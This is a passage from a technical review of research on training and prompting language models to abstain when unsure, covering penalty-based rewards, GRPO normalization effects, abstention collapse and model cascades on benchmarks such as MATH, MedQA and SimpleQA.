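But $99,076.92 is right if both salaries rose by 40%, which seems the most natural reading, so the answer key may well be wrong. Such errors matter a great deal under extreme penalties. If one key in a hundred is wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly still averages slightly below zero at λ = 100.

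In another case, DeepSeek-R1 faced a penalty of 25 and had to add up three groups of kittens: 7 adopted ones, three times as many from one cat, and 12 from another. Its reasoning raised concerns that the wording was ambiguous, and it abstained instead of answering 40. The penalty did affect its decision, but it led the model to abstain on a problem it could surely have solved.

### Why the results differ

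The two experiments differ in their questions, their wording and their models, so neither can show by itself which of these mattered.

The questions probably explain a good part of the difference. Models have much more to gain from abstaining on SimpleQA, since three of the four in the *Nature* experiment got at least half of it wrong or unanswered. SimpleQA also asks for isolated facts, and a model that hasn't retained a fact may give different answers on different attempts, which the consistency check detects. On a maths problem, the model works through a chain of steps to a definite result, and the chain may look convincing even if one step is wrong. The best evidence that the questions matter comes from the sweep, where the same models, with nearly the same prompt, went from never abstaining on MedQA to abstaining on as much as 21% of GPQA, where they make more mistakes. Difficulty can't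 fully explain this, though, because some models got about a third of MedQA wrong and still never abstained.

Wording may have helped too. Mohamadi and colleagues stated the payoffs and left the models to work out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues' suggested wording for a penalty of 1 includes the conclusion, "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct", which saves the model a calculation and gives it a plain instruction. Whether the prompt uses penalties or credits seems to matter less. In a small side test, Kalai and colleagues got similar results when they stated error penalties instead of credits for abstaining.

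The models in the *Nature* experiment were also newer. They were run in February 2026, while the sweep included models as old as GPT-4o. Developers may have begun to reward abstention in newer models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-thinking, which could explain the difference in responsiveness. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini fits this explanation. With only the question in the prompt, o4-mini abstained on 3% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini on 63%, so only GPT-5-mini could abstain much less when the prompt told it to guess. Training in reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were among the least responsive models in the sweep.

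Running the older models on SimpleQA and the newer ones on MedQA, with both sets of prompts, would settle much of this. Until someone does, Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cannot override a model's training looks too strong, because their sweep contains exceptions and all four models in the *Nature* experiment responded to the penalty. But no model in either experiment came close to following a high threshold, which is the best argument for putting the penalty into training, as Mohamadi and colleagues go on to do.

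### If users never state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues accept that a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use, because users rarely specify a threshold. If its scoring fitted the context, a closed rubric could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which an open rubric doesn't test because it states the penalty.

But an open rubric does test whether anyone can control when a model abstains. This needn't be the user. A company that builds a product on a model normally writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's question, and could state the threshold there. This works only if the model follows such instructions. If the repair firm with the part-number assistant had asked for a 75% threshold, it would have gained little if the model kept giving part numbers it was 50% sure of.

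A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and guess the rest of the time, so it is not enough for a model to respond to stated penalties. Good results with the rubric stated would be weak evidence of how it treats users who never mention one. A benchmark can reveal this problem by including each question with and without the rubric, as the *Nature* experiment did, and publishing both sets of results. The closed-rubric results show how cautious the model is by default, while the open-rubric results, at several penalties, show how much a developer can change that caution.

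## Training with a fixed penalty for errors

A penalty stated in the prompt changes most models' answers too little, so a designer who wants a larger effect can put the penalty into the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches using one small model and one set of medical exam questions. When they raised the penalty in the prompt from 1 to 5, the model's abstention rate went from 6.6% to 5.9%, slightly the wrong way. When they trained copies of the model with those penalties, the copies abstained on 46% and 93% of the questions. (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites another experiment, RiskEval, in which abstention stayed nearly flat whatever penalty the prompt stated.)

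### The procedure

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. It is ordinary RLVR with a ternary reward, and it works like this:

1. Add permission to abstain to every prompt, in a form that a program can recognize. The medical prompts had a fifth option, "I don't know", and stated the payoffs.
2. Sample several answers to each question. These experiments used eight.
3. Grade each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. An answer the program can't read counts as wrong and loses a further λ/2, which gives the model a reason to keep to the format.
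4. Give each right answer 1 point, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −λ.
5. Update the model with a variant of GRPO.
6. Every ten steps or so, test the model on held-out questions. Record its coverage, conditional accuracy and average reward, and keep the version with the highest reward.

Before training with the penalty, a short warm-up with a right-or-wrong reward teaches the model the answer format. On the medical questions, the warm-up alone raised accuracy from 33% to 48%, almost entirely because the model stopped running out of space before it answered. It is therefore fairer to compare a penalized model with a copy trained the same way with λ = 0, since any reward would look good compared with the original model.

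### Logic puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who never lies, or a knave, who never tells the truth. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say about each other. Mohamadi and colleagues trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, each with a different penalty for errors. They used 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants for training and 10,000 new puzzles for testing. About two thirds of the training puzzles were easy, and the rest had nested "if" and "if and only if" statements.

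| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Abstained on easy puzzles | Abstained on hard puzzles | Wrong, of all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | almost never | almost never | about 15% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 50% to 83% | 5–10% | 60–95% | under 2% |
| 10 | 91% | about 10% | over 95% | under 1% |
| 20 | 95% | always | always | none |

(The error rate for λ = 1 may be a little higher. In a later test the same model got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves 3%.)

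About a quarter of the way through training, the model trained with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By the end, it was answering nine out of ten of them again, while still abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty had not damaged the model's ability to solve puzzles. This seems right, because a model that had lost that ability would be unlikely to have recovered it so quickly under the same penalty.

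At λ = 20 the model never recovered, even though a much better policy was available. The λ = 10 model, scored with a penalty of 20, still averages 0.56 points per puzzle, while abstaining on every puzzle earns 0. Training failed to find the better policy because of the training algorithm, not the payoffs.

Some of the abstention on hard puzzles may have little to do with doubt. The model could use at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and before training it hit that limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones. The prompt also included an instruction to abstain if the model couldn't reach a clear answer in about that space. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues read, the stated reason was lack of time or excessive length. With a higher limit, the model might have answered many of those puzzles correctly.

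### Competition mathematics and medical exams

The MATH benchmark consists of competition problems. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model, on 3,994 of the benchmark's harder problems and tested it 16 times on each of 2,538 others. The table gives percentages of all answers, except in the last column.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
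|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8% |

Errors fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and most of that reduction came with little loss of right answers. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers per 100 and less than one right answer. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers, but also 19 right ones. If the models otherwise knew the same things, about 88% of the answers withheld in that last step would have been right. That is just under the 91% threshold for answering at λ = 10, so withholding them is worthwhile at that penalty but not at λ = 5.

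Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models were abstaining on the right problems by testing the λ = 0 model on the problems where each penalized model usually abstained. The λ = 0 model solved 88.5% of problems overall, but only 34% of the 154 that the λ = 1 model avoided and 75% of the 878 that the λ = 10 model avoided. The λ = 10 model's abstentions were also justified on average, since 75% is well below the 91% threshold for answering. But an average can hide a good deal of over-abstention. For example, the λ = 0 model solved one logic puzzle in every attempt, while the λ = 10 model declined it 72% of the time.

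The model knew much less about the medical questions, which came from MedMCQA, a collection of entrance exam questions. Qwen3-1.7B got 50% right when it answered everything. With λ = 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With λ = 5, it got 87% of its answers right but answered only 7% of the questions, so users would get about six right answers per 100 questions instead of 50. The results were similar on MedQA, a dataset of long patient case descriptions that the model had not trained on, where it answered 6% of the questions and got 86% of those right.

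At λ = 10 the medical model abstained on more than 99% of questions. Unlike the collapse on the logic puzzles, this may have been close to the best policy, because no medical model got more than 87% of the questions it answered right, and the threshold was 91%.

### Scoring each model at every penalty

The next table scores all five MATH models at all five penalties, in points per problem. Bold marks the best score in each column.

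| Trained with | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| λ = 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

No model scores best in every setting. The differences are larger on the logic puzzles, where the λ = 0 model averages 0.84 points when errors carry no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty is 20. These results are a strong argument against ranking models by a single score.

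On MATH, though, a designer could use fewer models than the table lists. The λ = 1 model comes within 0.013 points of the best score at every penalty from 0 to 5, and falls clearly behind only at 10. A designer unsure whether to penalize an error by 1 point or 5 could train with λ = 1 and lose almost nothing. Between them, the λ = 2 and λ = 5 models have the best score in only one column, by a margin small enough to be chance.

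### Other payoffs on the same scale

Two other groups fixed the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, a. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, a for abstaining and −1 for an error, the confidence threshold for answering is (1 + a)/2, so their results can be compared with Mohamadi and colleagues' on the same scale.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two open models with seven to eight billion parameters on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. Its main version uses a ternary reward with a = 0, so the threshold is 50%. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong. Training with a right-or-wrong reward changed this to 60% right and 40% wrong. Training with the ternary reward gave 57% right, 19% wrong and 24% abstentions, which is about four fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than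 with the right-or-wrong reward.

The behavior also carried over to school maths. On GSM8K, the trained model abstained on 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. Another method fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" on questions it had failed, and the resulting model abstained on 91% of GSM8K problems. Results were weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. Even with documents, the Llama model got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, so at a penalty of 1 it would have scored slightly higher by never answering.

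Wei and colleagues also trained with a = −0.5 and a = 0.5. The last three columns show scores per 100 questions, calculated from their results on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Equivalent λ | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1/3 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 1/3 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | **50.1** | **37.2** | −1.6 |
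| 0.5 | 75% | 3 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 45.2 | 34.7 | **3.1** |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining strikes the best balance and that a reward of 0.5 makes the model abstain too often. But they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which sets the penalty for an error at 1, the same penalty that a reward of 0 trains for. If the right penalty for an error is 3, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 is the only one of the three worth using.

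In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four rewards for abstaining on MedMCQA with two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. Each cell gives the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained on.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
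| −0.25 | 38% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The tests used only about 100 questions, so any of these figures could be off by ten points, but the contrast between the models is too big to be noise. The same payoffs made Qwen usefully cautious and Granite useless. A likely reason is that before training, Granite got about 48% of its answers right and Qwen about 71%. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes that abstention takes over once the penalty exceeds the odds of being right at the start of training. In its experiments with a model that started at 70%, those odds were 2.34. When the penalty was a quarter of that value, the model abstained on 1–3% of problems. When it was four times that value, the model abstained on at least 99%, including problems it had solved in every attempt before training. So it's worth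 measuring a model's accuracy before choosing its penalty.

A model can also fail to learn abstention because it never tries it. Before training, Granite abstained on MATH problems only 0.03% of the time, even though it was allowed to. With eight samples per problem, only about one problem in 400 produced an abstention for the reward to act on. After training, it got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on medical questions, with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of MATH problems and got 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right.

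They present this as a success because errors halved compared with the original model, while accuracy fell by only about ten points. It looks like a failure compared with the model that never abstained. Its conditional accuracy is lower (57% against 66%), and it scores worse at every penalty up to about 3.9, beyond which both models score far below zero. A model trained to abstain on random questions learns to say "I don't know" regardless of whether it knows the answer.

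### One model for any stated penalty

A developer can vary the penalty during training and state it in each prompt, hoping the model learns to adjust to it, instead of training a separate model for each penalty.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with a penalty for wrong answers. For each problem, they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 100%, put it in the prompt with the matching penalty, and applied that penalty. This method, which they call explicit risk thresholding, didn't work. The model made fewer errors as training went on, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold, and abstained too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise of training on so many thresholds at once and turned to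 training models to state their confidence.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 in random order, stating the penalty in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. A model that ignores the stated penalty receives the same average reward as it would under a constant penalty of 3.6, so training can settle on the behavior suited to 3.6 before the model learns to use the stated penalty.

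In October 2026, He and colleagues traced the failure of explicit risk thresholding to the way GRPO calculates advantages. For example, a model might sample eight answers, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the group's average reward is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. With a penalty of 9, these differences are nine times as large, at 6.75 and 2.25. But GRPO then divides them by the group's standard deviation, which is also nine times as large. Each abstention therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58 under either penalty, so raising the penalty has no effect.

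The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. The penalty's size has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 answers per question instead of eight didn't help.

They first stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few questions can dominate the updates, because penalties rise very steeply near a threshold of 100%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1 − t keeps every penalty below 1, but when they did this from the start, the model again failed to tell the thresholds apart. With no scaling, the model learned the difference early, but its abstention rate swung wildly. They therefore phased the scaling in gradually. At a 90% threshold, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −9 at the start of training, and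 these values shrink to 0.1 and −0.9 by the end.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions. Half were maths problems and half were questions about supplied documents, some of which lacked the necessary passages. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. On AIME, a difficult American maths contest, the model responded to threshold changes as small as one percentage point, and it kept responding up to 95%, which was higher than any threshold used in training. When it had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model with ordinary RLVR training (46.6% against 47.1%).

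Their diagnosis explains Wu and colleagues' failure better than it explains the weak response in Reinforced Hesitation. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that already omits the division by the standard deviation. They did not use the gradual scaling and trained for only about a quarter as many steps, so either difference could be the cause.

A model that follows the threshold can still misjudge what it knows. He and colleagues' larger, 30-billion-parameter model got 8% right on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer averaged 37 percentage points below the stated threshold, which implies that only about 9% of those answers were right. Higher thresholds made it answer less often, and so lose fewer points, but the answers it still gave were hardly better than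 the ones it withheld. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, training had improved the model's control but not its monitoring of isolated facts. The same model did meet its thresholds on GSM8K and AIME. He and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences between their versions could be due to chance.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own wording, from an instruction to be "very optimistic" to one to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention c, which ranges from 0 to 0.8. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's probability of being right exceeds c. On AIME, moving from the boldest wording to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the share of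 right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

They got there by changing what training maximizes. When they trained a model on the average reward at c = 0.4, it ended up always abstaining. Their replacement is

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(chance of not giving a wrong answer).

This has a slightly different optimum. Suppose every attempt at a question has the same chance q of being right. If q is at least c, the model should always answer, as before. If q is lower, it should answer with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) instead of never answering. At c = 0.8, a model with a 20% chance of success should still answer one time in four. Wrong answers then make up at most 1 − c of all responses to a question, including abstentions, which is a weaker requirement than a confidence threshold of c. This may partly explain why at most two thirds of the cautious model's answers on AIME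 were right, although a threshold of 80% should have given at least 80%.

In a third attempt in October, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. Their paper, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reports no consistent benefit from making the reward depend on the stated threshold. They scaled the payoffs by 1 − t from the start, which had failed for He and colleagues, and each run used about 12,000 sampled answers, compared with more than a million for He and colleagues. The result therefore suggests that small training budgets are inadequate more than it suggests that the task is impossible.

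Terven and colleagues did better when they left the model unchanged and trained a second copy to estimate the chance that each answer was right, showing only answers whose estimate passed the threshold. Compared with filtering by the model's own confidence, this method raised coverage on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 20% to 31% and cut the share of shown answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, without new training, the method scored below zero.

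### Passing abstained questions to less cautious models

Models trained with different penalties can also be combined. A system can query the most cautious model first and, if it abstains, query the next most cautious, and so on until one answers. Mohamadi and colleagues call this cascading. On the logic puzzles, a cascade through λ = 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. The λ = 0 model alone got about 84% right.

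On MATH, the results depend on where the cascade stops. The last column, calculated from Mohamadi and colleagues' figures, gives the share of answers added by the cascade's last model that are right.

| Models asked, in order | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Added answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 1.00 | 96% |
| 10, 5 | 82.6 | 5.4 | 12.0 | 1.34 | 88% |
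| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 83% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 1.53 | 75% |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 32% |

The λ = 0 model answers nearly every problem that reaches it, and about two thirds of those answers are wrong. Adding it to the cascade raises the score only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. At a penalty of 10, adding even the second model lowers the score, because its 88% accuracy is below the 91% threshold. The full cascade, which answers nearly every problem, would then score −10 points per 100 problems, while the λ = 10 model alone would score 35.

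The cascade's advantage over simpler systems is also small. Asking the λ = 0 model 16 times and taking the most common answer gets 91.1% right, slightly better than the full cascade, but uses ten times as many queries. At a penalty of 1, the best cascade in the table scores 81.7 per 100, while the λ = 1 model alone scores 81.4 with a single query. To gain those 0.3 points, the developer has to train and run four models, and the hardest problems take longer because all four models answer them in turn. The training may be practical for small models (the five medical ones took 138 hours of GPU time in total), but larger models need more GPU time.

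A cheaper option is to ask the same model again after it abstains, since another random sample may reach a solution. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the λ = 1 model's correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut its abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Errors rose from about 3% to 7%, so roughly four in five of the extra answers were right. At that accuracy, retrying is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is 1, but at a penalty of 10 the system should accept the first abstention.

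## How the training algorithm shifts the threshold

A penalty of λ puts the threshold at λ/(1 + λ) for a model that picks the option with the higher expected score. Training doesn't compare expected scores, but makes some outputs slightly more probable and others slightly less after each batch of samples. The model's final behavior depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into these adjustments and on how accurate the model is at the start. The same payoffs can therefore produce a model that answers too readily or one that abstains on everything, as Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model did at λ = 20.

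### How dividing by the standard deviation removes the penalty

He and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes penalties of 1 and 9 equivalent in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can also move the confidence threshold.

Suppose a model has almost stopped answering a question, so that in a group of G samples, one is an answer and the other G − 1 are abstentions. Each abstention scores 0. The answer scores r, which is 1 if right and −λ if wrong.

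1. The group's average reward is r/G, so the answer differs from the average by r − r/G = r(G − 1)/G.
2. The average squared reward is r²/G. Subtracting the square of the average, r²/G², gives a variance of r²(G − 1)/G² and a standard deviation of |r|√(G − 1)/G.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives an advantage of +√(G − 1) for a right answer and −√(G − 1) for a wrong one.

The size of r cancels, so λ no longer matters. With eight samples and λ = 4.5, for which the threshold should be 4.5/5.5, or 82%, the numbers are:

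| The one answer is | Reward | Advantage without the division | Advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |

With the division, a wrong answer counts as much as a right one, as it would at λ = 1, so training favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, answering averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 points, so it should abstain. The lone answer's average advantage is −0.57 without the division, which discourages answering, but +1.06 with it, which encourages answering.

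Che and colleagues derive this result for rare answers, but in a small group it can persist when answers are fairly common. The next table shows, for the same question, how the average total advantage of all the answers in a group changes as more of the eight samples are answers. This average is positive when training favors answering.

| Samples that answer, out of 8 | Without the division | With the division |
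|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 | +1.06 |
| 2 | −0.98 | +0.68 |
| 4 | −1.30 | +0.11 |
| 6 | −0.98 | −0.06 |

Averaged over all possible groups, the pushes with the division cancel out when the model answers this question a little over 70% of the time, though under the stated payoffs it should never answer it. The error is smaller for less certain questions. At 55% accuracy, the total is positive only when a single sample answers. Che and colleagues calculate that in large groups the answering rate at which the pushes cancel is roughly proportional to 1/G. For questions with accuracy between 50% and 82%, the number of samples per question therefore largely determines how often the model abstains, although that number is unrelated to how bad an error is.

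They checked the calculation on real questions by training a decision rule with only four parameters on top of an unchanged Qwen2.5-1.5B. With groups of 64 and 256 samples, the push did not depend on the penalty once answers were rare. They did not train a full model with the division, so they don't know how much extra guessing it causes in practice. *Honesty Is a Race* adds that the shift depends on how accuracy varies between questions, so two training sets with the same average accuracy can have different thresholds under the same payoffs.

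### Why a model that always abstains tends to stay there

A model can also end up abstaining on everything, and this can happen without the division. Let P be the chance that the model answers a question and q the chance that its answer is right. Answering scores m = q − (1 − q)λ on average, so the expected reward is P × m. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, and a small change in the log-odds changes P by P(1 − P) times as much. The push from the reward is therefore

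P(1 − P) × m.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. This makes sense because the algorithm can learn whether answering increases the reward only from samples in which the model answers.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as its outputs become less like those of the original model. It would seem to protect a model that used to answer nearly everything. But Che and colleagues show that its pull on the log-odds is

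β × P(1 − P) × (distance from the original log-odds),

where β is the strength of the penalty. It contains the same vanishing factor as the reward, so the two forces fade together. The distance grows as the model stops answering, but far more slowly than P(1 − P) shrinks. In their equations, with β = 0.01, the forces balance only when the model answers about one time in ten trillion.

The KL penalty for abstaining is also very small. If the original model answered 88% of questions, a model that abstains on every question incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. Standard training doesn't use the reverse form of the penalty, which averages over the original model's outputs instead of the trained model's and would grow without limit as the trained model's probability of answering approached zero.

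A model can stop answering questions it knows, even though m is positive on those questions and the push therefore favors answering, however weakly. This happens because questions share parameters. If most training questions are too hard to be worth answering, training on them lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on easy questions. By the time this effect fades, the model answers the easy questions so rarely that the push toward answering them is very weak. At an answer rate of 0.8%, that push is about 30 times weaker than at 50%.

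In this analysis, the collapse occurs only if answering every question loses points on average, decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal of limited range, and the model can choose to abstain during training. A model with a separate setting for each question, for example, would end up close to the right threshold on each one.

As the model answers less, it loses fewer points. Its average reward rises towards zero, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so after ten times as many steps about a tenth of the gap is left. Che and colleagues describe the result as a very long plateau. The few remaining answers gradually shift towards questions worth answering, and the model can eventually recover, but this may take far longer than anyone is willing to train.

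Some training systems discard groups in which every sample has the same reward and draw new ones. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because the discarded groups had no effect on the model and the average update per sample drawn stays the same. It also requires a lot of sampling when the model rarely answers. If the model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the system has to draw about 125 groups on average to find one that contains an answer.

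### Models that went silent on questions they could answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory with short factual questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, and a penalty of 4.5. For training, they chose a mix of four fifths hard questions, which the model got right 15–35% of the time, and one fifth easy questions, which it got right at least 90% of the time. On this mix, answering everything would average around −2 points per question, and answering only the easy questions would average about +0.15.

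The experiment trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B in three runs with different random seeds. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the exact probability of answering could be measured. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't have caused the results.

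On 500 easy questions held back from training, the models' median chance of answering started at 100%. After ten steps it was below 1% in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When forced to respond, the models still got 94–97% right, so they hadn't forgotten the answers. In each run, for at least 432 of the 500 questions, a strict statistical test showed that the model's accuracy was above the 82% threshold at every check.

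Che and colleagues repeated the three runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping everything else the same, including the random choices. The median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the original runs, the reward's push was zero on a fixed set of questions, and the KL penalty's pull on the decision to answer was below a billionth. In the comparison run, the reward's push was 108 on the same scale.

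The problem is hard to see in the reward curve. The rise from −2 to 0 is more than nine tenths of the possible improvement, and only the last 0.15 points come from answering the easy questions.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps, although this model started out more cautious, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, its median chance of answering the easy questions was 100%, well above where it had started. The mean was only 65%, so it still abstained on many of them.

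These runs show that a collapse can be fast and severe, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the mix of questions to produce one, tested a single family of models, and forced the choice between answering and refusing into the first token. They also address an apparent counterexample, the ternary reward that Wei and colleagues used without runaway abstention. That reward had a penalty of 1, so the division could not change it, and answering everything may not have lost points on Wei and colleagues' data. Their figures support this, since with retrieved documents their Llama model got 49% right and 44% wrong before training, so its answers already gained slightly more points than they lost.

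### When rising accuracy rescues a run

*Honesty Is a Race* describes a similar collapse in a model that was free to reason before writing either a number or "I don't know". Its prediction that abstention takes over once the penalty exceeds the starting odds of being right follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If k of n samples abstain, and GRPO subtracts the average without dividing, an answer has an average advantage of

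(k/n) × (q − (1 − q)λ).

This is negative in every such group when λ is greater than q/(1 − q). The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the questions were school maths problems from GSM8K. On 2,000 training problems, with eight attempts at each, 70.1% of its answers were right, so the critical penalty was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of the test problems. Each training run lasted 100 steps.

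| Penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Threshold t | Seeds | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1/4 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more |

The run at 2.93 doesn't fit the simple prediction. At the model's starting accuracy, an answer lost 0.18 points on average, so abstention should have taken over. But the reward also favors right answers over wrong ones, and the model got better at the problems. Within 40 steps, more than 75% of its answers to the training problems were right, and after that an answer gained points on average.

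The title refers to this race between improving accuracy and disappearing answers. At a penalty of 9.38, the model needed 90% accuracy but reached only 80% with one seed and 77% with the other before it stopped answering, at some point between steps 40 and 80.

The model's accuracy on the problems it answers doesn't seem to have risen mainly because it skipped the hard ones. At a penalty of 0.59, where it skipped almost nothing, its accuracy still rose from 71% to 79% in one run and from 73% to 79% in the other.

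Experiments on a different task give stronger evidence that improvement can save a run from collapse. A 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. It could claim without proof that the conclusion followed, for a fixed reward, or try to show that it didn't, for a larger reward if a program accepted its argument. The unproven claim was the safe option, like an abstention. A control version rewarded attempted arguments at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward for an attempt was the same at the start, but the model couldn't raise it by getting better at the task. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below break-even, five of the normal runs ended with the model still attempting arguments on most problems, two were inconclusive and two collapsed. All nine control runs collapsed.

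The surviving maths run at λ = 2.93 had only one seed and no lottery version. The model also didn't follow the 75% threshold closely. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. Even allowing for the model's improvement, 11% looks too low for the harder problems. In these short runs, raising the penalty mostly switched the model from answering nearly every problem to answering almost none.

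### Changing the algorithm

The simplest way to fix the shifted threshold is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the penalty keeps its intended size. But this doesn't prevent a collapse, since the Qwen models that stopped answering factual questions and GSM8K problems were all trained without the division.

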